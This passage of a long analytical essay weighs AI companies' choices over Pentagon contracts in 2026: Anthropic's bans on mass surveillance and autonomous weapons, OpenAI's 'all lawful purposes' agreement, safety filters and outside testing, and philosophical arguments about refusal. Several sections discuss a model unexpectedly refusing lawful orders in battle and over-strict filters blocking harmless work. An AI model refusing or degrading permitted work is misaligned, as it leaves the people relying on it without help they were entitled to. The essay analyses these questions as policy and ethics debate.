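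Even a model that is nearly always right can be unfit to choose whom to kill. Suppose armed drones watch 100,000 people, of whom 100 are enemy fighters, and the model identifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time. It would target 99 fighters and 999 civilians, so about ten in eleven of the people attacked would be civilians. At 99.99% accuracy, it would target about 100 fighters and 10 civilians, so about one in eleven would be a civilian.

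So this reason weakens as models improve, and it may eventually support the opposite conclusion. If soldiers in the same place would have shot 20 civilians by mistake, withholding a model that would have shot fewer means more deaths. The model should be judged against soldiers, who aren't required to be perfect. A provider that refuses on these grounds should say what test results would lead it to lift the ban, and review the ban when it releases a new model. Otherwise people will suspect that it would keep the ban whatever the tests showed.

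Anthropic also objected that some uses are wrong even if the model works perfectly. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

Better models make this objection stronger. Suppose a government searches the messages of 100,000 people for 100 peaceful dissidents. With the less accurate model, it would also investigate 999 people who had never criticised it, and might give up because this wasted police time. The more accurate model would let it find almost exactly the people it wanted to silence.

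A similar objection applies to autonomous weapons, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people and a machine might not. Amodei's essay also asked for red lines on these weapons. But in the emails the court describes, his objection was that Claude was unreliable. If that was Anthropic's main reason, its refusal to help with autonomous weapons is more temporary than its refusal to help with mass surveillance.

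Anthropic also argued that surveillance law is out of date. New legislation would remove this reason for refusing, however good or bad the models were by then.

| Anthropic's reason | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Claude can't reliably choose whom to kill | A model that makes fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do |
| Claude may collect more about Americans than its user intended | A model that keeps to what the user asked for |
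| Surveillance law was not written for AI | A law that deals with AI surveillance |
| Mass surveillance violates Americans' rights | Only a good argument that it doesn't |

The distinction also affects what a provider should offer its customer. The two sides can work together on reliability, for example by testing the model in exercises, but if the use itself is wrong, helping the customer get better at it would be worse than doing nothing.

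### Whether elected governments should decide

Many people who disagree with Anthropic object to a company deciding whether AI may be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. They don't claim that these uses are good. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he thinks it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Stanciuc reports that the court's majority likewise wrote that balancing the risks is up to the President and the Secretary of War.

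This is a serious objection. Unlike a president, Amodei was not elected and cannot be voted out. Generals also know much more about war than software companies do. If army lorry makers could choose which battles their lorries were used in, a country's defence would depend on those companies' political opinions.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms without claiming to direct the army. An elected government's authority to build a prison doesn't give it a right to a particular architect's work. The Pentagon remained free to use other models, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors to choose from. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin as saying in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

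A company has no legal obligation to accept a contract offer, but a democracy can sometimes compel companies to help, just as it can conscript soldiers. Hegseth threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act, but instead labelled Anthropic a security risk. If he had used the Act and the courts had upheld the order, Anthropic would have faced the much harder question of whether to disobey the law.

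Anthropic had both bans in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change them. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. Thayer's point about embedding would be stronger if Anthropic had added the bans after the military came to depend on Claude, which would have resembled SpaceX's reported shutdown around Kherson.

One detail of Michael's testimony counts against Anthropic. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and its leaders may have meant the offer kindly. But commanders can plan around a fixed ban more reliably than around a decision Anthropic has yet to make. If Michael's account is right, the exception would have given Anthropic more power over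 particular operations than the ban did.

The freedom to decline also has a limit. If only three companies could make a model the military needed, and all three refused, they would in effect decide whether the military could have it. That did not happen in February 2026, because OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But companies have little freedom to decline if doing so loses them their other customers. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

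The argument from democracy is weakest on the surveillance of Americans, because the reason to defer to elected officials is that voters can replace them. A government that can read everyone's messages can find out which journalists are investigating it and which of its own officials are talking to them, and use that to make itself harder to replace. Saying that the voters will decide is therefore a poor excuse for a company that helps build such a system.

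Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to work out where one person lives, works and worships from location records that an agency has lawfully bought. Doing this for 330 million Americans would take 165,000 analysts a full year. No agency could hire that many, so nobody needed a law to prevent it. A model could do the work instead, which would remove this practical limit without any change in the law.

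In that situation, refusing leaves the decision with Congress, while agreeing allows the surveillance to begin before Congress has considered it. Congress knows about AI and could have passed a law by now, so its silence may amount to consent, or it may just mean that Congress is slow. A company can't tell which, but it can see that nobody has yet voted for a system that would watch the whole population.

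In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, objects to "regulation by contract", in which procurement officials and companies settle the rules for military AI. He would like a standing panel of technologists, commanders, lawyers and legislators to set binding standards. That would be much better, but until such a panel exists, accepting "any lawful use" is also regulation by contract, because it leaves the customer to decide whatever the law doesn't cover.

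### The charge that the line is arbitrary

Rutter's main complaint is that Anthropic's ethics are selective. The company was willing to supply its models for missile and cyber defence. The military also used Anthropic's models against Iran, in a campaign that struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours. He concludes that Anthropic's position is "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".

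The campaign began on February 28, the day after Trump's order. By then Trump had threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it wasn't helpful during the phase-out, and Anthropic couldn't shut down models the Pentagon had already deployed. So it had little choice about whether the military used Claude in those first days. But it can't disclaim all responsibility for the campaign, because it had supplied Claude for military work long before, under terms that ruled out only some military uses.

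Any line will have similar cases on either side of it. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, but a town still needs a speed limit. The better test is whether there is a good reason to draw the line near where it is.

If a model suggests a target and an officer checks it, the officer may notice that the supposed barracks is a school. The officer can also be held to account for approving the strike. Neither safeguard exists if a weapon attacks without human review.

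But the officer needs time to check each target. Striking 1,700 targets in 72 hours means one every two and a half minutes. A single officer's approval at that rate would have been close to worthless, while 50 officers dividing the work could have spent about two hours on each target. The military may also have chosen many of the targets months earlier. Without knowing how many officers reviewed the targets and when, outsiders can't tell how different the permitted use was from the forbidden one. Anthropic had a good reason to forbid removing the human, but the ban doesn't guarantee that the human does anything useful. Requiring that officers have enough time and information to reject a target would have protected more people.

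The distinction between Americans and everyone else is harder to defend. If mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, it presumably does so in Gaza as well as in Ohio. Yet Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, and by the end the company had offered to drop every restriction except its two bans. Under those terms, the Pentagon could have used Claude to search an archive of a foreign population's phone calls, like the one Unit 8200 kept, if American law allowed it.

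Anthropic has a better argument than fundamental rights for treating Americans differently. Domestic surveillance can help a government avoid being held accountable by its own voters, which foreign surveillance usually can't do. This is a good reason to think domestic surveillance is worse, but it doesn't show that recording millions of foreigners' calls is acceptable.

Rutter also accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for selling AI even though Amodei has predicted that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Even if this is hypocritical, it has no bearing on whether Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms, because a company that acts wrongly in one matter can still be right to refuse to take part in another.

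Hypocrisy might be a reason to doubt Anthropic's sincerity, and Hegseth called its refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". But if Anthropic refused in order to look good, it took a large financial risk to do so. It feared the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and Hegseth had threatened the most damaging of them before Amodei refused. Amodei had also made the same arguments privately, in emails to Michael, before the dispute became public.

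### A supplier that can restrict its product in wartime

The Pentagon argued that it could not safely depend on a company with Anthropic's views. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

Anthropic has no back door into deployed models, so the argument that persuaded the D.C. Circuit was about future ones. Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude. The Pentagon could keep using an old version, but it can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" while its enemies upgrade theirs. It would eventually have to install a new model, which might refuse an order in battle. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of important operations failing because an overly constrained model shut down unexpectedly.

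This risk is real, because software that refuses to plot the path of an incoming rocket endangers a soldier equally whether the refusal came from malice or excessive caution. Testing each new model before use can miss such faults. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that government lawyers said AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware.

However, that is true of every large model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model from a supplier with no moral objections could still refuse at the wrong moment, or obey an order that a safer model would have flagged. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

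It is odd to trust a supplier less for saying openly what it won't do. A company that secretly planned to sabotage the Pentagon would have done better to accept the terms on February 27 and keep quiet. The Pentagon might answer that a company with strong moral views could later add other restrictions without announcing them. That worry is fair, but a military can address it by requiring a list of the restrictions a supplier trains into its model, advance notice of any changes, and time to test each version. It can also keep a second supplier ready. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That rule addresses sudden changes without forcing any company to sell a model.

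The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth could lawfully prefer a "clean break" to examining every use of Claude by every contractor. Even if that is right, the danger of relying on Anthropic is not a reason for Anthropic to drop its bans, since the Pentagon could avoid that danger just as well by finding another supplier, with the help Amodei had offered.

The danger does give any provider that keeps supplying the military a duty to disclose its model's restrictions before anyone's life depends on the model. The provider may refuse to help with something, but it shouldn't leave soldiers to discover the refusal under fire, even if it has excellent reasons for refusing.

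### Whether legality is enough

"Any lawful use" has advantages as a moral standard. Laws are public, legislatures can change them, and courts can enforce them. The law already forbids much, including deliberate attacks on civilians. A provider that adopts this standard does not need its own view on every question of military ethics, and its customer knows which uses are allowed.

An act can be lawful and still be terribly wrong. When Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams campaigned against Polaroid's part in apartheid, the fact that the passbooks were legal would not have answered their objection. If a government does wrong through its laws, a supplier that promises to help with anything lawful has promised to help with that wrong.

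The standard also depends on who decides what is lawful, and for a secret programme that is usually the customer's own lawyers. The US government's own lawyers wrote the torture memoranda, and a provider that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have had trouble objecting to work they had approved. A court might eventually have disagreed with them, but only after somebody had found out about the programme and sued.

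The law can also change after a company signs. The company might be content with today's surveillance rules and find two years later that a new government has loosened them. It would then have to help with uses it never considered or break its contract.

A provider should still consider the law as well as its own conscience, since companies vary widely in their moral judgment. An act's legality is some evidence that it is permissible, and the evidence is stronger if lawmakers have thought hard about that kind of act. Governments have argued for generations over which targets an army may attack, and officers can be tried for breaking the rules, so a software company should be slow to think it knows better. By contrast, if Amodei is right that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind, the legality of AI surveillance is little evidence that it is acceptable.

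In Lepora and Goodin's terms, relying on well-considered law can lower a provider's responsibility, because it gives the provider some reason to believe that its customer is doing nothing wrong. But it can't make the customer's act less bad. If an agency lawfully tracks everyone who attends a protest, the tracking limits those people's freedom just as much whether or not the provider's contract mentions the law.

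Accepting "any lawful use" doesn't by itself make a provider complicit, since the Pentagon might never do anything wrong with the model. But the provider would have given up its contractual right to object before it knew how the Pentagon would use it.

### The uses Anthropic allowed

Refusing two uses doesn't reduce Anthropic's share of the blame for anything else, because Lepora and Goodin's formula treats each wrong separately.

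Anthropic also got involved in warfare knowingly. In the contracts The Intercept obtained, Anthropic and its rivals agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage". Helping a legitimate military fight well may be admirable, but a company that chooses to do it has to accept that some of the operations it helps with may be wrong.

Amodei could not say whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If Claude suggested the school as a target and officers carelessly approved it, Anthropic contributed to the wrong they did. How much blame the company deserved would depend partly on whether it had seen Claude make that kind of mistake before and whether it had warned the Pentagon.

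Anthropic justified its ban on autonomous weapons by claiming to understand how its models fail. But a model that mistakes a school for a barracks when it controls a drone may make the same mistake when it advises an officer. If Anthropic knew enough to forbid the first use, it probably also had a duty to test the model for the second and to tell the Pentagon plainly where the model was weak. It would have less excuse for failing to do so than a company that knew less about its models.

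Anthropic may also have a duty to learn more about what happens afterwards. Amodei said in his February statement that the company had never objected to any particular military operation, which was meant to show that it was a dependable supplier. This policy is sensible for a company that can't see the intelligence behind a strike, but it removes one way for Anthropic to avoid contributing to a bad operation.

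Asking questions also proved risky. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the executive whose question Michael complained about had asked Palantir about the January 3, 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working.

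The Pentagon had some reason to worry, since a question during an operation could lead to a refusal. But if a military treats every question as disloyalty, its suppliers will stop asking and know less and less about what they are helping to do. The two sides could agree to leave questions until an operation is over and direct them to people with the right clearances. Anthropic doesn't need to approve each strike in advance, but after a missile hits a school, it should try to find out whether its model was used to help choose the target.

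## OpenAI's acceptance of Pentagon work, 2026

OpenAI's usage policy still banned all military work just over two years before the company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI now makes the *engagement argument*, that a careful company can do more good by supplying the military and shaping how it uses AI than by staying out. The agreement is a good test of this argument because OpenAI announced much the same limits as Anthropic and got the work.

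### From a ban to a contract

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy forbade activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed the blanket ban without announcing it, in a rewrite meant to make the policy clearer. The new policy forbade users to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson said that this applied to the military too, but that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) reported that the company still ruled out communications surveillance.

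The old ban was clear, but it may have had little effect. OpenAI had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military staff already seemed to be using versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Banning even paperwork also goes further than most people's objections to military work, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for narrowing the ban.

Critics worried about OpenAI's new policy. Lucy Suchman, who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought OpenAI could now support command systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, said the policy emphasised compliance with the law, and developing weapons is often lawful. The contract OpenAI signed in 2026 largely matched Khlaaf's reading.

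### What the agreement permits

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, and published some of the wording the next day. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a standard that the blogger thezvi calls "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI also announced three "red lines". It would not let anyone use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two are close to the bans Anthropic had refused to drop.

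| | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring"; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate ban | None where law or Pentagon policy requires a human to approve them |

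The clause on weapons is much weaker than the red line. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The next sentence of the contract requires testing before anyone uses AI in autonomous systems, which suggests that the contract doesn't rule such systems out.

OpenAI relies on its technical arrangements to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI says such weapons would need models running on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. Depending on the cloud is a real obstacle for a drone that has to react instantly or whose signal the enemy can jam, but it doesn't rule out all autonomous weapons. Ukraine steered drones over a satellite link, and a model in a data centre could in principle choose a target and send its coordinates to a missile.

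The surveillance clause changed within days. Under the first version, an agency that had lawfully bought millions of Americans' location records might have argued that its monitoring was allowed because the law already constrained it. Scientific American reports that OpenAI hastily added protections after heavy pressure from its staff and the public. The March 2 amendment forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

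The amended clause deals with much of what had worried Anthropic. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) had described the fear that AI would let the Pentagon do far more with information it can already collect, from social media posts to gun permits. The clause seems to cover deliberate monitoring of that kind. But it doesn't cover accidents, and Dario Amodei had warned that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon accepted this wording three days after excluding Anthropic, which suggests that wording was not the only obstacle to an agreement between them.

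OpenAI also says that future governments can't weaken its limits by changing the law, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". That would remove one of the worst problems with "any lawful use". But among the published clauses, only the reference to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 2023, clearly specifies one version of a rule. The National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 have years in their names, but Congress has amended both many times. Other clauses refer only to "applicable law". An unpublished clause might settle whether later changes apply.

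OpenAI released what it called the relevant language, not the whole contract. The blog longform.social noted that its sources included neither a signed contract nor a Pentagon statement presenting OpenAI's red lines as contract terms. The government later released some contract documents but blacked out the section on system oversight.

### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI has a better claim to have improved on Anthropic's position on enforcement. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or alter a deployed model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other protections around its models) and will involve engineers and safety researchers with clearances. It also says it will not supply a model without safety training. If all of this is accurate, OpenAI can stop some forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic could mostly only forbid them.

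It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters, which could block some of its uses. In February, a senior official had told Axios that it was unworkable to have Claude unexpectedly block some applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In early March, days after reaching the agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon still insisted that no vendor could "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). Perhaps it trusted OpenAI to use the filters sparingly, or perhaps the unpublished terms limit what they may block.

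OpenAI may also have less discretion now than it had in February. If a stricter filter counts as degrading a model that troops depend on, the June presidential memorandum requires OpenAI to ask the customer before tightening restrictions.

### Moving the Pentagon off Claude

An internal memo dated March 6 gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products as part of the six-month phase-out, TheNews reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Counting from that date, the deadline was September 2.

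In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites a Reuters report that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's tools, so replacing the model also meant checking or rebuilding them. The radio station WDEZ reported on March 19 that some military users were delaying the switch because they thought Claude was better than its rivals, while others were preparing to go back to it once the dispute was over.

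By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

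The Pentagon appears to have narrowly missed its deadline. On September 10 Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Asked on October 11 about Anthropic's models at the Pentagon, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said "It's already been replaced" and that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

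These accounts are consistent if the Pentagon moved the last tenth in September. But Sankar knows most about Palantir's systems, and Michael said those had moved off Claude long before. Sankar's answer therefore doesn't prove that Claude was gone everywhere else. Both men also had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had pushed Anthropic out, and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

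Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. If so, OpenAI's models were by then part of a system that helps the military choose targets. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, but that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets, and other officers may have examined them earlier. But 14 seconds is not enough if the planner's approval is supposed to be the safeguard, and OpenAI's published terms set no minimum review time.

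### The case for engagement

OpenAI gave two reasons for signing: the US military needs good AI because its adversaries are adopting it, and the country needs AI companies and the government to work together. According to the engagement argument, a careful supplier can also improve the military's use of AI in ways nobody else can.

An engineer who works with targeting officers might notice that they approve the model's suggestions without opening the photographs. She could then change the software so that they have to open them first. An outside critic would learn about the problem from a newspaper, after the military had bombed the wrong building. The supplier can also build filters that a customer might never think to ask for, and officers are more likely to listen to someone who has helped them for a year than to someone who signed a petition.

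A company that works with the Pentagon can also set a precedent. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If those terms became standard, the limits OpenAI negotiated would also apply to all its competitors' models. Anthropic's history gives this argument some support, because its two bans stayed in place as long as it was an accepted supplier. Once the Pentagon had replaced Claude, Anthropic had no contract through which to limit how the Pentagon used other models.

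None of this makes the supplier innocent. It contributes more than a company that stays out and knows more about what it is contributing to, so Lepora and Goodin's formula assigns it more blame for any wrong that still happens. The engagement argument is that fewer wrongs will happen, as an aid worker in the Rwandan camps might have said of the deaths from cholera. (This depends partly on who would do the work otherwise, which is a separate matter.)

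So the argument holds only if the supplier's influence works, and that takes four steps. Someone at the supplier has to notice an abuse and tell a person with the power to act. The company then has to object, and the military has to give way. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, engagement stops one abuse in sixteen. At 90%, it stops about two in three. Filters avoid most of these steps because they work automatically, but they can only block what they detect.

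### Evidence of influence

The absence of known serious abuses doesn't show that a supplier has influence, because outsiders can't easily tell whether safeguards on a classified network prevented abuses or secrecy hid them. Better evidence would be something the military wanted to do and gave up, or a protection it accepted only because the supplier insisted.

OpenAI has a few possible examples of influencing the Pentagon's terms, all from around the time it signed. It says it rejected the Pentagon's draft language asking for "minimal refusal rates". It also obtained the March amendment, which is the best evidence so far that a supplier can change the Pentagon's terms, though the employees and customers who protested deserve much of the credit. Defenders of engagement can rightly reply that only a company with a contract could turn those protests into a contract term. But the Pentagon also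 had an unusual reason to accommodate OpenAI that week, because it had just thrown out the supplier it relied on.

OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, and asked it to try to resolve the dispute. This seems to have had no effect. Hegseth made the label official days later, and it was still in force when Reuters reported in September that an appeals court had upheld it. The episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's influence over how its own models are used, because the label concerned a competitor, but it does show that the government could ignore OpenAI's objection and still keep it as a supplier.

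The Pentagon also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI expected to be an important forum. If the group recommended a restriction that the Pentagon had opposed, and the Pentagon then adopted it, that would be influence, but attending meetings alone is not.

A customer can also influence the developer. In January 2024 OpenAI said the military could not use its technology to develop weapons. The clauses it published in 2026 do not forbid this use if it is lawful. OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons, such as the growing threat from other countries. But a company that hopes to influence its customer should be able to say which of its own limits it will keep.

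OpenAI could provide much better evidence without revealing any operations. It could publish, after a delay, how many requests its filters blocked in each broad category, how often the Pentagon asked it to loosen the filters, and how often it agreed. The number of blocked requests alone wouldn't prove much, because a high number might mean the filters were stopping harmless work.

### Checking safeguards on a classified network

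OpenAI says its arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, meaning independently of the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot yet verify what OpenAI finds, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding no violations.

Even OpenAI may find this difficult, because a filter can process the text of a request but often can't determine its purpose. If an analyst asks a model to list everywhere a phone has been, the request may look the same whether the owner is a foreign spy or an American journalist. The filter could flag all such requests, but then people with clearances would have to sort through them.

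A filter meant to catch forbidden requests could also flag many harmless ones. Suppose users send a million requests a day, 100 of which cross a red line, and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 harmless ones every day. If one reviewer can check 100 a day, OpenAI would need about 100 reviewers. With five, it would have to leave most of the flagged requests unreviewed or make the filter less sensitive. We therefore can't tell how much protection "personnel in the loop" provide without knowing how many there are and what they are allowed to see.

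Outsiders could still check a lot. An independent team with clearances could send the system forbidden requests disguised as ordinary work and publish the percentage that got through, though secrecy would prevent it from publishing details. It could also inspect a random sample of real requests and report to the congressional committees that oversee secret programmes. The team should not depend on OpenAI or the Pentagon for its next contract.

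### Whether the supplier could still leave

A supplier's objections carry more weight when it might leave. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. This right wouldn't apply if the Pentagon did something wrong that was lawful and outside the stated limits. OpenAI also couldn't act on a secret breach until it found out about it.

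Fear of government reprisals would probably do more than the contract's money to keep OpenAI from leaving. The original agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic feared losing billions from the reprisals against it. Any supplier thinking of leaving now knows that Anthropic faced them even though it had offered to help with the handover. In October, 17 former officials from both parties warned in a court brief that the ruling upholding the label would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). If they are right, even a supplier that hardly needs the Pentagon's money has reason to stay quiet.

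A company can make itself harder to intimidate by deciding early what would make it end a contract and telling its staff and customers. Keeping a promise that thousands of people know about is easier than starting an argument about principles in the middle of a war. OpenAI has partly done this by publishing its red lines, but it has said only that it could end its contract if the Pentagon crossed them, not that it would.

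The Pentagon has become less dependent on any one supplier. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake, and Sankar says that people building tools in Palantir's software now choose among several. OpenAI could therefore justify leaving more easily than SpaceX could justify its reported shutdown around Kherson, because soldiers who lost ChatGPT could turn to Gemini or Grok. But a threat to leave would also worry the Pentagon less. OpenAI was probably in its strongest bargaining position in the last days of February, when the Pentagon had just lost Claude and had not yet found a replacement.

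## Does refusal only shift the work to someone else?

In most of these disputes the customer found another supplier, or expected to. A new manufacturer made napalm after Dow stopped, Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models. So suppliers often tell critics that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. Politicians say much the same about arms exports. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes the British prime minister Tony Blair as saying in 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

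The claim that someone else will do the work can mean that refusing makes no difference, because the customer will get an equivalent product elsewhere and do equal harm with it. It can also mean that refusing makes things worse, because the developer who takes the work will be less careful. These claims can't both be true of the same contract, but it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

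The claim that refusing makes no difference to the victims does not by itself justify supplying the customer. If they would suffer equally whoever the supplier was, they lose nothing when a company refuses, so the company needs another reason to accept, usually that it wants the business. The claim that a substitute would be worse does give a moral reason to accept, but it needs much more evidence. The supplier has to know who would replace it and whether its own extra care would help the people at risk.

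### George and the keener chemist

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George who can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes them and wants to refuse. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research faster. The older man is offering George the job partly because of that candidate's enthusiasm.

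Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so it seems they should tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so other people's plans can determine what anyone ought to do. George would have to give up one of his deepest convictions because a stranger happened to be keen on chemical weapons. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions that his actions ought to come from.

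Williams defended people like George, but he accepted that preventing a greater harm can sometimes matter more than integrity. In his other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he did not think this was obvious.

It is unclear whether a company has integrity to lose in this sense. A company has no life to build around a cause, and it can drop a commitment by editing a web page, as Google did in 2025. A company's researchers are much more like George. Williams's argument therefore gives more support to an engineer who won't work on a weapons contract than to a company that won't sign one. A company that recruited its staff by promising to stay out of weapons does have a reason to keep that promise even if a rival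 takes the work, but that reason doesn't depend on Williams's argument.

### What else a refusal changes

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, was much less sympathetic to Williams and took the excuse more seriously. His 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (cited here in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. If that were a good excuse, it would also cover a hired killer and the operator of a gas chamber, because somebody could always be found for those jobs too. Most people reject the excuse when they see this, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their results would find it hard to answer.

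He answered that a refusal affects more than who gets the job. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. An AI company that refuses a surveillance contract can likewise put its engineers on something better. A refusal on principle can also make the research less respectable. Colleagues who hear why the scientist turned the job down may think harder about taking such jobs themselves, whereas if he takes it, the disappointed applicants will only complain about the shortage of posts.

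Glover admitted that this effect is tiny for an obscure scientist and might be large for somebody like Bertrand Russell. Only a few companies can make the best AI models, so each of them is closer to Russell's position. When one refuses, employees at its rivals hear about it and ask their own managers what they would do.

The scientist might instead take the job and secretly work as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover warned that someone who lies all day at work will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. This plan would be even worse for an AI company, because soldiers might rely on a model that the company had deliberately made useless. The company would also be the kind of saboteur that the Pentagon's supply chain label was meant for.

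These side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover accepted that a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. He thought that people who refuse in such a case risk leaving others worse off to keep their own hands clean. He compared them to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks and she falls back in.

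Glover also thought we confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. We can admire someone who refuses at great cost and still think they made the wrong choice. Similarly, Anthropic's willingness to lose billions of dollars is a good reason to respect the company, but it doesn't show that its refusal made anyone safer.

### Replaceable workers

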